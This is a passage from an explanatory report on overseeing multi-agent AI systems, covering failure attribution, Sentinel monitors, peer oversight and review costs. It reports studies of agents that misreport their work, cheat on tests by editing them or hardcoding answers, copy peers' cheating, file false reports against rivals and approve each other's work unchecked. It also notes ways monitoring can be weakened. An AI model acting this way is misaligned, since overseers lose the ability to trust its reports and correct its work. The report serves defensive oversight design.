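The researchers therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. They recorded the runs through a proxy between the agents and the model. Each trace includes every agent's inputs and outputs, along with the agents' settings and a description of the system. The researchers then removed parts of the traces to see how much each part helped. In the following results, the reader was a model that could look up individual steps and knew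 the correct answer or test result:

| What the reader received | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No settings or system description | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs alone | 54% | 17% |

The 76% improvement in step accuracy that Chen and colleagues report is relative. In absolute terms, full traces helped the reader find the right step in 13 more runs out of 100, and the reader still missed it in 70. The main experiments used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, so the difference between the rows is more informative than the absolute scores.

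Rerunning part of the system helped a little more. The software chose up to three suspicious steps. For each one, it replayed the run to that point, changed the agent's input to steer it away from the suspected mistake, and examined the next three steps. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but barely changed agent accuracy.

In Magentic-One, the reader found the right step in 52% of runs when the error was in the last third, but in only 8% when it was in the first third. The researchers suggest that early errors, such as a poor division of the task, often become visible only after later work fails. This matters for oversight of an orchestrator, because the orchestrator divides the task.

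### CHIEF and the search for causes

Wang and colleagues' method, CHIEF, turns the log into a graph of causes before looking for the error. A language model divides the run into subtasks, guided by two worked examples of similar tasks. It breaks each agent's work into observations, thoughts, actions and results, and links the steps that pass information to one another.

Next, the model writes down what each subtask should have achieved. For the schema subtask, one criterion might be that refund amounts keep their cents. The model then works backwards from the last subtask, marking the subtasks that did not meet their criteria, then the suspicious agents within them, and finally the suspicious steps.

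The last stage separates causes from consequences. If a step received correct inputs but produced a wrong result, the error started there. If its inputs were already wrong, the model follows the data back to the step that corrupted them. In the migration, it would trace the failing refund test through the copied records to the whole-number column. For agents stuck in a loop, the model checks whether the planner kept repeating a failed instruction or the executor kept failing at reasonable ones. It also discards errors that a later step corrected.

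This process does not rerun the system, so the model's judgement that a correction would have made the run succeed is untested. CHIEF still scored far higher than the original methods in its developers' tests. When given the correct answer, it found the right step in 52.0% of short runs and 29.3% of long ones.

Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran CHIEF with two newer models and did not match these results. CHIEF found the right step in 8 of the 58 long runs with one model and 6 with the other, compared with 17 in the original paper. The change of model may explain part of the difference, and the researchers were comparing CHIEF with their own method, but a company considering CHIEF should probably expect lower accuracy than the published figures.

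### CoLFA and the effect of newer models

Luo and colleagues propose CoLFA, which selects relevant steps with fixed rules and then calls a language model once. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result. It then finds the last agent to act apart from that one and traces its work backwards, using hand-offs and distinctive numbers, names or quotations that appear in several steps. It keeps steps by the remaining agents only if they link directly to those already selected. The model receives the selected steps in detail, with references in place of repeated text, and a short overview of the whole run.

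In the migration, CoLFA would start with the orchestrator and then probably trace the test sub-agent. It would include the schema sub-agent's script only if something linked it directly to the test, such as the refund column's name appearing in both. If the rules left the script out, the model couldn't choose it, because it has to pick from the selected steps.

On Who&When, CoLFA used about a tenth as many tokens as CHIEF. The table compares both with Liao and colleagues' method, which traces how errors spread and searches separately for loops. The table gives Luo and colleagues' results with the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

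| Method | Correct answer supplied | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF, original paper | Yes | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, rerun by Luo and colleagues | Yes | 64.3% | 41.3% | 56.9% | 10.3% |
| CoLFA | Yes | 68.3% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | No | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

Some of the progress since 2025 comes from better models rather than better methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with simple prompts, without any graph or selection of steps. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of short runs and 35.7% of long ones, which is about as good as the specialised methods. Judging by the percentages, the test seems to have covered only about half of the Who&When benchmark,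 so the figure for long runs may be just 10 of 28. The benchmark has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training.

How the log is presented can still matter a great deal. When Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the whole log with the original all-at-once prompt, it found the right step in 2 of the 58 long runs. With CoLFA's selection and prompt, the same model found it in 19.

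Very long runs remain difficult. The LongRCA benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps each. Without access to the correct answers, CoLFA found the right step in 21.8% or 23.6% of runs, depending on the model, and named the right agent in about 52%. On average, the step it chose was about 35 steps from the labelled one.

### Marking each agent's text

These methods all need a log, which may not exist if someone has copied an agent's answer into an email or a report. The hidden signatures mentioned earlier can then preserve the text's authorship. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains how to create and read them.

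To mark an agent's text, the software derives two keys from the agent's identity. The first sets a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases in the model's scores for possible next tokens. The software uses the second key and the preceding tokens to shuffle the vocabulary before applying this pattern, so the same word can become slightly more likely in one place and slightly less likely in another.

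If xⱼ(a) is how well token j fits agent a's pattern, the auditor's score for a window of w tokens starting at position t is

f(t, a) = (1/w) · (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)).

To find the boundaries between agents, the software calculates at each position how far the best-fitting agent is ahead of the runner-up and looks for lasting changes in this lead.

The method works only if agents are honest and apply their marks, so an operator could avoid it by switching off the marking. The operator also needs control over the model's scores, which companies that sell access to closed models generally don't offer.

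The marks identify only which agent wrote what, so finding the cause of a failure takes another step. When the researchers test failure attribution on logs without agent names, they first use the marks to identify who wrote each part and then look for the error. Any mistake in the first step carries over to the second.

### How far human experts agree

Accuracy in these benchmarks means agreement with human labels, and the experts themselves don't always agree. Chen and colleagues measured this for the three people who labelled TraceElephant, all of whom had at least a year's experience of building and debugging such systems. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

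α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the first round of labelling, alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Chen and colleagues call this substantial agreement for agents and moderate to substantial agreement for steps. A common, stricter rule of thumb treats values above 0.8 as reliable and values below 0.667 as too weak even for tentative conclusions. Chen and colleagues also say that the runs were divided among the three experts, so it is unclear how many runs more than one person labelled independently.

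The experts later discussed uncertain cases until they all agreed. This makes the final labels more consistent, but it doesn't show that another group would have chosen the same steps. Some errors counted against the automatic methods may therefore be reasonable alternative answers, as when choosing between the schema sub-agent's blocked command and its script.

The Who&When labels also rest on expert judgement. According to Liao and colleagues, the experts assessed what a correction would have achieved but didn't rerun the system to check. Each run has exactly one labelled error, so the labels are a poor fit for failures that build up from several small mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether CHIEF works on such failures.

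### Sorting cases or assigning blame

Current methods are accurate enough to help a person decide where to look first, and they can suggest several steps instead of one. *StepFinder*, by Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), ranks all the steps in a run by error score. It converts the text of each step into numbers that represent its meaning, and a small neural network trained on synthetic failed runs uses these to score the step. This takes 0.6 seconds for a short run and 3.6 seconds for a long one.

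*StepFinder*'s first choice was the correct step in 28.8% of short runs and 21.3% of long ones. The correct step was among its top three choices in 60.3% of short runs and 30.5% of long ones. If an engineer investigated 100 long failed runs and read only the three suggested steps in each, she would see the decisive error in about 30. In the other 70, she would have to recognise that none of the three was right and read further. Zhu and colleagues chose different settings for the short and long runs, so the results may be worse on a system the method wasn't tuned for.

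The same accuracy is far too low for assigning blame automatically. The best overall result that Luo and colleagues report on Who&When came from CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which named the right agent in 69.6% of runs and the wrong one in almost a third. On LongRCA, almost half of the identifications were wrong. If the sub-agents belong to different companies, such a mistake could decide who pays for the damage. Even within one company, it can lead developers to fix the wrong agent and leave the real fault in place.

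Deployed systems also present problems that these tests leave out. Every benchmark run is a known failure with a labelled culprit, so the scores don't show how often a method would blame an agent for a failure caused by something else, such as an outage at an outside service. The correct answer is often unavailable in deployment, and without it the agent accuracy of the full-trace reader in TraceElephant fell from 65.9% to 59.1%. The methods also assume the log is genuine, although *Hearsay* found that readers often miss careful alterations.

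Before blaming an agent, an auditor should test the suspected cause wherever possible. The shop could make a copy of the migration, restore the exact decimals in the refund column, copy the records again and run the original 212 tests. If the refund totals then match, the schema change caused the mismatch. Whether the test sub-agent or the orchestrator shares responsibility for the launch depends on what they were told to check.

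## Peer review by other AI agents

Failure attribution starts after the refund totals are already wrong, whereas a reviewing agent could have examined the test file before the shop switched over. It might also notice problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a sub-agent that changes an expected refund total to match a wrong one. Unlike PeerReview's witnesses, which compare a log with a program, the reviewing agent has to judge whether the work is good.

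### Choices in setting up a review

If the orchestrator assigns the reviewer, the check isn't fully independent, so it is better for the harness to start a reviewer by a fixed rule, for example whenever a sub-agent edits a test file. Sub-agents can also review each other, which avoids running extra agents, but then each reviewer's own work needs approval from the agent it is reviewing.

The reviewer's material limits what it can find. In the migration, it could receive any of the following:

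| Material | What the reviewer could find | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent's final report | "All tests pass" | It is the claim in question |
| The output, such as changed files | The skipped refund test and the whole-number column | It doesn't show how the sub-agents got there |
| The full trace | Also the blocked command and the first, failing test run | It is long and includes the sub-agent's justifications |

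An agent's report alone is a poor basis for reviewing its work. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents on simple reading, writing and search tasks in deliberately disrupted environments. Some agents left failures out of their reports or claimed to have performed operations they had not, although nobody had attacked them or asked them to deceive.

The trace has a different weakness, because a reviewer may simply agree with a plausible comment that the refund test is obsolete. Showing the reviewer the actions and results before the sub-agent's explanations would probably help.

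A review before an action can prevent harm but delays the work. A review afterwards can only help repair the damage, which is acceptable for a draft report but not for an email to every customer. It makes sense to review the migration just before the switch, when the engineer can still easily restore the old column.

Finally, the reviewer may be able to block an action or only advise on it. Advice helps only to the extent that its recipient acts on it. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, ordinary hand-off notes weakened even correct reviews.

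### Sentinel Agents

Some designs use dedicated agents for the checking. Gosmar and Dahl (2026), in *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, propose agents that watch the messages in a shared conversation and report suspicious ones to a Coordinator Agent. The Coordinator sets the rules and decides the consequences, such as revoking an agent's access or isolating it. Gosmar and Dahl argue that in a system with agents from several vendors, this gives more consistent protection than leaving security to each agent. A Sentinel that sees all the traffic may also notice patterns that no other agent can see on its own.

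A Sentinel's position determines whether it can block anything:

- A sidecar runs next to one agent and checks the messages that agent sends and receives.
- A proxy sits between the agents, so every message has to pass through it. It can block any message, but it adds delay and can bring down the whole system if it fails.
- A continuous listener receives a copy of all messages. It causes no delay, but by the time it raises an alert the other agents may already have acted.

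Developers can combine these, for example by letting a proxy block the most dangerous messages while a listener looks for slower patterns.

None of these positions makes the check independent, because the Coordinator receives the alerts and controls the Sentinels' rules. If the shop made its orchestrator the Coordinator, the orchestrator could ignore an alert about its own report or raise the alert threshold. The engineer would need to receive the alerts directly.

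Gosmar and Dahl built a continuous listener for a travel-planning system with three agents and tested how well it detected attacks. A language model from a different family wrote 1,000 test messages. Half were attacks, including hidden instructions, attempts to extract data, false statements, misuse of tools and impersonation. The harmless half included difficult cases, such as messages that quoted an attack to discuss it. The researchers compared a few fixed text rules with two small language models that ran on a laptop, then combined each model with the rules and a check for unusual behaviour.

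| Detector | Attacks found, of 500 | Harmless messages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 12B with rules and behaviour check | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| Qwen3 8B with rules and behaviour check | 276 | 58 |

Adding detectors didn't always help. The rules found no attack that Gemma had missed, and they raised 27 more false alarms. They did help Qwen, but much of Qwen's weakness came from its alert thresholds. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds on half of the messages, Qwen's detection rate on the other half rose from 39.7% to 68.9%, while its false-alarm rate rose only from 1.6% to 4.1%.

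Half of the test messages were attacks, a far higher share than a live system is likely to receive. If 100 of 10,000 messages were attacks, then at Gemma's measured rates the Sentinel would catch about 84 of them and also flag about 1,130 harmless messages, so roughly 93% of its alerts would be false. Harmless messages in real traffic are probably easier to classify than those in the test, but anyone reading the alerts would still need a way to sort them.

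Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on the laptop. That is fine for a listener but too slow for a proxy that holds up every message, at least on such hardware.

Gemma did worst on false statements, finding 68 of 100, which is a more serious problem for the engineer. It judged them from its own knowledge, which may be enough to catch a wrong fact about the world but gives it no reason to doubt a claim like "all tests pass". A Sentinel would need the test file or the trace to tell that such a claim is false.

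The evidence on longer patterns is also limited. In 100 short conversations, the behaviour check flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones, but also all 25 in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. Gosmar and Dahl didn't test whether a separate monitor can detect colluding agents, although this is one of their main arguments for having one.

### Peer k-oversight

Before running any agents, a developer can work out whether a reviewer has the power to prevent harm. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) describes a decision process as a graph. One agent chooses the next step at each decision point, and some end points are harmful. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have guaranteed a harmless outcome whatever the other agents did.

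Let R(p) be the set of agents responsible along a harmful path p. The process ensures peer k-oversight if

|R(p)| ≥ k for every path p from the start to a harmful outcome.

In other words, whenever something goes wrong, at least k agents could each have prevented it alone.

Suppose the schema sub-agent, as the builder, submits a database change that a reviewer can approve or block. If a harmful change goes live, the builder could have submitted a safe one, and the reviewer could have blocked the harmful one. Each had a guaranteed way to prevent the harm, so k = 2.

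Suppose the orchestrator can now override a block, while approved changes still go live automatically. If the reviewer approves a harmful change, it no longer had a guaranteed way to stop it, because the orchestrator might have overridden a block. The orchestrator couldn't have stopped the change either, because it never sees approved changes. Only the builder had a guaranteed way to prevent the harm, so k falls to 1, even if the orchestrator never uses its override.

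| Arrangement | Who could have guaranteed prevention in the weakest case | k |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer can block, with no override | Builder, reviewer | 2 |
| The orchestrator can override a block, and approved changes go live automatically | Builder | 1 |
| The reviewer advises, and the orchestrator decides on every change | Builder, orchestrator | 2 |
| Reviewer and orchestrator must both approve | Builder, reviewer, orchestrator | 3 |

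The third arrangement has the same k as the first, but its reviewer has no power. A company that wants a check on its orchestrator therefore has to look at which agents are responsible as well as how many.

Mohsen and Naumov prove, as their main theorem, that if a process ensures k-oversight with any number of agents, its decisions can be divided among just k agents with the same guarantee. In their example, six factories release waste one after another into three lakes. Each factory chooses between two of the lakes, each lake is connected to four factories, and the fish in a lake die only if all four choose it. If one agent decides for all six factories, k is 1. Three agents with two factories each achieve k = 2, but so do two agents if one controls the first three factories and the other the last three. Either agent can send one load to each lake, and the other can then add at most two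 to any lake, so no lake receives the four loads that would kill its fish.

A second theorem provides a fast way to find the highest possible k and a suitable division of the decisions. The procedure works backwards from harm:

1. Level 0 contains the harmful outcomes and every point from which harm is unavoidable.
2. Level 1 adds every decision point with a direct step into level 0, along with any point from which all routes lead to points already marked.
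3. Each further level repeats this with the points marked so far.
4. The level of the starting point is the highest k that any division of the decisions can achieve. If there are several possible starting points, the lowest of their levels counts.

In the override example, this puts both the review and the override on level 1, because either decision can send a harmful change live. The builder's submission is on level 2, so k = 2 is possible. The method then gives all the decisions on one level to the same agent. The shop would restore k = 2 without adding any agents by letting the reviewer, instead of the orchestrator, decide whether to lift a block.

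Mohsen and Naumov connect their idea to separation of duty, the security principle that different people should carry out the critical steps of a process. They argue that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and (k + 1)-oversight against k agents working together. This is true only if the remaining agent recognises the harm and acts. The definition is based on what an agent could have done, so a reviewer that approves everything unread counts as much as a careful one. A reviewer could always guarantee safety by blocking every change, but a company would soon stop using it.

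The theorem is also compatible with a third reviewer being useful. It concerns the power to prevent harm, whereas people usually add reviewers because each one misses things.

### How shared errors weaken a panel of reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each miss 30% of faults, and an objection from any one of them stops a change. If their misses are independent, a fault gets past all three with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%.

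But some faults may be invisible to all three, perhaps because the reviewers use the same model or read the same misleading trace. Let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses, q the share that none of them can see, and n the number of reviewers. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past everyone is

P = q + (1 − q) · ((m − q) / (1 − q))ⁿ.

The fraction in the brackets is each reviewer's miss rate on the faults it could in principle see. With m = 0.3, q = 0.1 and n = 3, this rate is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%, and

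P = 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.222³ ≈ 11%.

Each reviewer is exactly as good as before, yet four times as many faults get through. More reviewers hardly help:

| Reviewers | Faults missed by all, independent errors | Faults missed by all, with 10% invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Each extra reviewer can also raise false alarms. If three reviewers each independently object to 10% of sound changes, and a single objection is enough to delay a change, together they delay about 27% of sound changes.

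Measurements suggest that models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On average, the models were wrong on 32% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair.

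Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of effectively independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · φ̄),

where φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and φ̄ = 0.391, n_eff is 2.18. If φ̄ stays the same, no number of additional models can raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79, so people's errors overlapped too, but much less.

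Unanimous agreement among the nine models was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it might seem. They gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A company can't easily replace the panel with the best model, because it has to know the correct answers to find out which model is best.

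Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs that people disagreed on, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and several of the models are now old. Judging sentence pairs is also quite different from reviewing a database migration. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result with ten openly available models that judged which of two answers was better. Their ten votes contained as much information as 3.51 independent votes.

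Choosing different models helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Changing the model family or prompt style at best reduced the overlap in errors. A 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Kohli, found that on some benchmarks they agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time.

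A check that involves no model, such as rerunning the shop's original tests, is probably worth more than another reviewer on the panel.

### Reviewers that favour their own model's work

A reviewer that uses the same model as the builder has an additional bias. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) recounts that early studies found language models rate their own output more highly than other models' output. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models can recognise their own text, and that the better they recognise it, the more they favour it.

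A model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is better, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tests for bias by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models ranked answers to specialist medical questions, including their own. Each model placed its own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The bias persisted when the judges had a detailed marking scheme.

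Hiding the author's name from the judges wouldn't remove the bias, because they showed it when they didn't know who had written what. Telling them who had written each piece reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 positions.

The preference can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that every judge favoured its own output to some degree. Judges based on Qwen also favoured other Qwen-based models in nine of twelve pairings. A company that wants an impartial reviewer should therefore avoid the builder's model and models closely related to it.

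These studies are about ranking or scoring answers, so they don't show how often a reviewer would approve a faulty change because its own model wrote it. But an orchestrator and its sub-agents often run on the same model, and a reviewer that the orchestrator starts may well use it too.

### False reports and automatic bans

A reviewer also has to report what it finds, and its reports have to be true. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when agents can report each other for breaking rules. They built three simulations in which agents compete by marketing products on social media, running rival chatbots, or fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each simulation were "bad". In one version, the researchers trained the bad agents on unrelated harmful material, such as insecure code and bad medical advice. In three others, they prompted the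 bad agents to win at all costs, with or without instructions to misuse the reports.

Under the simplest rule, the system immediately removed any agent that was reported. The bad agents used this rule to eliminate competitors. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the specially trained bad agents filed many false reports, although their training did not involve reporting, and the system removed well-behaved agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that they did so out of self-interest, because an agent that overfishes harms everyone who shares the lake.

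They then tried four other rules:

- In the checked version, a small language model examines each report, and only confirmed reports lead to removal.
- In the backfire version, a rejected report also removes the agent that made it.
- In the reputation version, reports from agents with a record of false reports count for less, and may not trigger a check unless other agents report the same target.
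- In the escalating version, each additional false report counts more heavily against an agent in the calculation than the one before.

The last two versions calculate an agent's reputation ρ from its v confirmed and f rejected reports. The simpler one uses

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

Everyone starts at 2/3, which is just enough for one report to trigger a check. The weakness of this formula is that a dishonest agent can offset false reports with true ones. The escalating version therefore uses

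ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + c · (1 + 2 + … + f)),

where c sets the severity of the penalty. With c = 3 and no confirmed reports, two false reports reduce an agent's reputation to 0.17, compared with 0.40 under the simpler formula.

The following scores are for the specially trained bad agents. They measure how well each removal rule removed rule-breakers while sparing the other agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

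| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report leads to removal | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Automatic removal did worse than chance in five of the twelve combinations of simulation and bad agent. Checking the reports matched or beat automatic removal in all twelve, and the escalating version ranked first or second in eleven. Removing agents that filed false reports worked very well when the researchers had told the bad agents to flood the system with reports, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. A reviewer that risks removal for one wrong objection might also stop objecting, though the study didn't measure this.

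Agents inside one company's system usually have less reason to compete, so they may make fewer false reports. The results are more relevant to delegation chains between companies, where a booking agent could profit from blaming an airline's agent. In either case, an unverified accusation shouldn't be enough to shut an agent down.

### How one agent's cheating affects the others

An agent may also copy another agent's rule-breaking instead of reporting it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 420 teams and seven models. Each team had three agents running the same model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had scripted.

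Each of the three agents had to write a short program that passed five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. For example, one program had to identify leap years, but a test wrongly expected 1900 to be one. An agent could pass all five tests only by cheating, either by editing the test file or by writing the expected answer for that case into the program. The researchers added pressure by saying that three earlier attempts had failed. They also told the agents not to discuss their tasks.

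After all three agents had run their tests once, the scripted member either admitted to writing in the expected answer and added that "everyone does it", said that it had left its faulty test failing and explained why in its report, or stayed silent.

| Model | Cheated, silent peer | Cheated, honest peer | Cheated, cheating peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
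| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Both overall effects were statistically significant, but DeepSeek accounts for much of them. Several models always cheated or never did, which left no room for influence. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote in the expected answer before its first test run and never read the scripted message.

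Some agents also repeated the peer's excuse. Among the agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal or common practice after the cheating peer's message, compared with 3.4% when the peer was silent. Some told the user they were following the team's established practice. A reviewer that can read such messages may mistake the excuse for a company rule, so it should get its rules from the engineer, not from the agents it reviews.

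In half of the teams, the researchers told the agents that a human auditor would review the chat. In these teams, 6.3% of agents made forbidden posts about their tasks, compared with 3.2% in the others, although the researchers had expected fewer such posts. Most of the posts pointed out the contradictory test, and several were addressed to "the team lead", so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to. Cheating was slightly less common in the teams told about the auditor, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

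Announcing an auditor didn't reliably lead agents to report the cheating peer. In their final reports, 31.0% mentioned the peer's cheating when they expected an auditor and 29.0% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Reporting rates varied far more between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the peer in at least 90.0% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 86.7%, and the other five models in 20.0% or fewer.

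GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't read the confession, so little can be inferred from its failure to report it. The other four models usually had read it but rarely passed it on. This doesn't prove they were protecting the peer, because nobody had asked them to report misconduct. An engineer who wants such reports should probably request them explicitly and test whether the chosen model delivers them. Ozer and colleagues sent only one scripted message per team, so the effect of working with a cheating agent for longer is unknown.

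### Pairs that approve each other's work

Agents that review each other repeatedly can fall into the habit of approving unverified work. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that each checked a short program for bugs and then accepted or rejected the other's check. A rule let them accept only on the basis of the partner's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but the agents could exchange only messages of up to 200 characters, so following the rule meant always rejecting. Agents earned points for correctly judging whether their partner had done the task properly, which usually favoured accepting.

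Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted unverified work twice, saved that moment, and restarted from it under different conditions. Three models provided fifteen such histories each. These are some of the results:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards end, and the agents know: both still accept | 56% of rounds | 100% | 97% |
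| Rewards end, and a new agent replaces one partner: the remaining agent still accepts | 73% of its verdicts | 99% | 56% |
| Rewards end, and both lose their memory: both accept | 0% of rounds | 0% | 0% |

The new agents never accepted unverified work after the rewards had ended. But while the rewards continued, they soon learned to, and the old pattern often returned even when the new agent ran a different model. A company that finds two agents approving each other's work without checking it would therefore do better to clear both memories than to replace one agent. Penalties were unreliable. An auditor's message that named the violation and deducted points cut joint acceptance to 19% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82% and 86% with the other two models.

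"Collusion" is a strong word for this behaviour. The agents broke the rule on evidence, but their partner's work was usually sound, so they had no faults to hide. Cahyono tested how they would treat faulty work by removing the limit on messages and planting faults in one partner's work. Agents that had been approving each other could now read the complete logs, and they rejected the faulty work in 133 of 135 cases. This result does not suggest that they were shielding their partners, and it is a practical reason for the shop to send reviewers the full record of a sub-agent's work.

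## What independent oversight costs

If the shop sends reviewers the full record of every sub-agent's work, somebody has to store the records, pay for the models that read them and look into the alerts. The records may also contain customers' data.

### Storing and searching traces

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the cost of storing and processing the logs would be impractical. The available measurements suggest that storage is fairly cheap and that most of the cost comes from processing.

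In *The Hidden Footprint*, Yu, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured the data agents leave on disk after a task. In a live system that prepares supply-chain quotes, the median task left 715 kilobytes, but one in ten left 81 megabytes or more. At that system's average, a company running 10,000 rounds a day would accumulate about 560 gigabytes daily. Keeping everything for six months would take roughly 100 terabytes, which would cost about $2,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of 2 cents per gigabyte.

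Much of this data is repetition, because some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step. In a stress test, an agent that read a 2-kilobyte status file 200 times produced 323 megabytes of records. On ordinary reading tasks, LangGraph stored 5.10 megabytes per task and OpenAI's Agents SDK stored 0.33, yet either record was enough to reconstruct the exact conversation the model received at each step. Seven of the frameworks keep records, and storing each repeated passage only once shrank those records by a factor of 4.8 to 32.7 while leaving the histories just as recoverable. The frameworks differ in their recovery features, so not all of the extra data is waste.

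Searching costs more, because providers charge for every token a model reads. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 audited benchmark tasks at an average cost of about $0.60 each. It was checking for flaws in the tasks, not in agents' runs, so the figure is only a rough guide. At that price, reading 10,000 runs a day would cost about $6,000 a day.

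### Model time for reviewers

Checking can cost about the same whether a cheap or an expensive model did the work, so its share of the bill varies widely. *UserSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents in conversations with several turns, lists these costs per task in Chinese yuan:

| Model doing the work | Agent | Judge and reviewer | Checking as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 710.5 | 81.2 | 10% |
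| Claude Opus 5 | 170.4 | 64.2 | 27% |
| Grok-4.6 | 110.8 | 77.5 | 41% |

The agent figures are averages and the checking figures are medians, so the shares are approximate.

A reviewer can also increase the original agent's token use. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), which tests how well agents protect private data, adding an auditor roughly doubled the tokens per task, although the auditor itself used only 23% to 24% of the new total. Most of the increase came from the working agent, which had to carry the auditor's notes in its context. The cost probably rose by more than the token count, because the auditor wrote more than it read and output tokens are priced higher than input tokens. At the list prices of Claude Opus 4.7, where output costs five times as much as input, the auditor would account for about half the bill and the total cost would roughly triple.

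Some higher figures include work other than reviewing. *Tokenomics* (2026) attributes 59.4% of tokens in 30 software tasks to the code-review phase, but that phase includes one agent rewriting the code in response to the other's comments. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), reviewing 465 agent-written code changes took about 85% of the tokens and fixing them took the rest. That total excludes the tokens used to write the original code.

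A review with a small token budget can still be useful. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's code reviewer with different token budgets. Using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. Reducing the budget lowered its performance more on model-written code than on human-written code. The test couldn't measure how well it finds bugs that nobody had found before.

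The benefit also depends on how hard the task is. Anthropic built applications with a planner, a builder and a separate evaluator. In one run, this system built a game at over 20 times the cost of a single agent, partly because of the planner and the longer build. Its game was playable, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's input. With a newer model, the evaluator was unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones.

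### Delay before an action

Sealing a log entry takes microseconds, but a model that reviews an action before it runs may take seconds. If a run has 1,000 sequential actions and each review takes 10 seconds, reviewing them all adds 2 hours and 47 minutes, while reviewing 72 adds 12 minutes.

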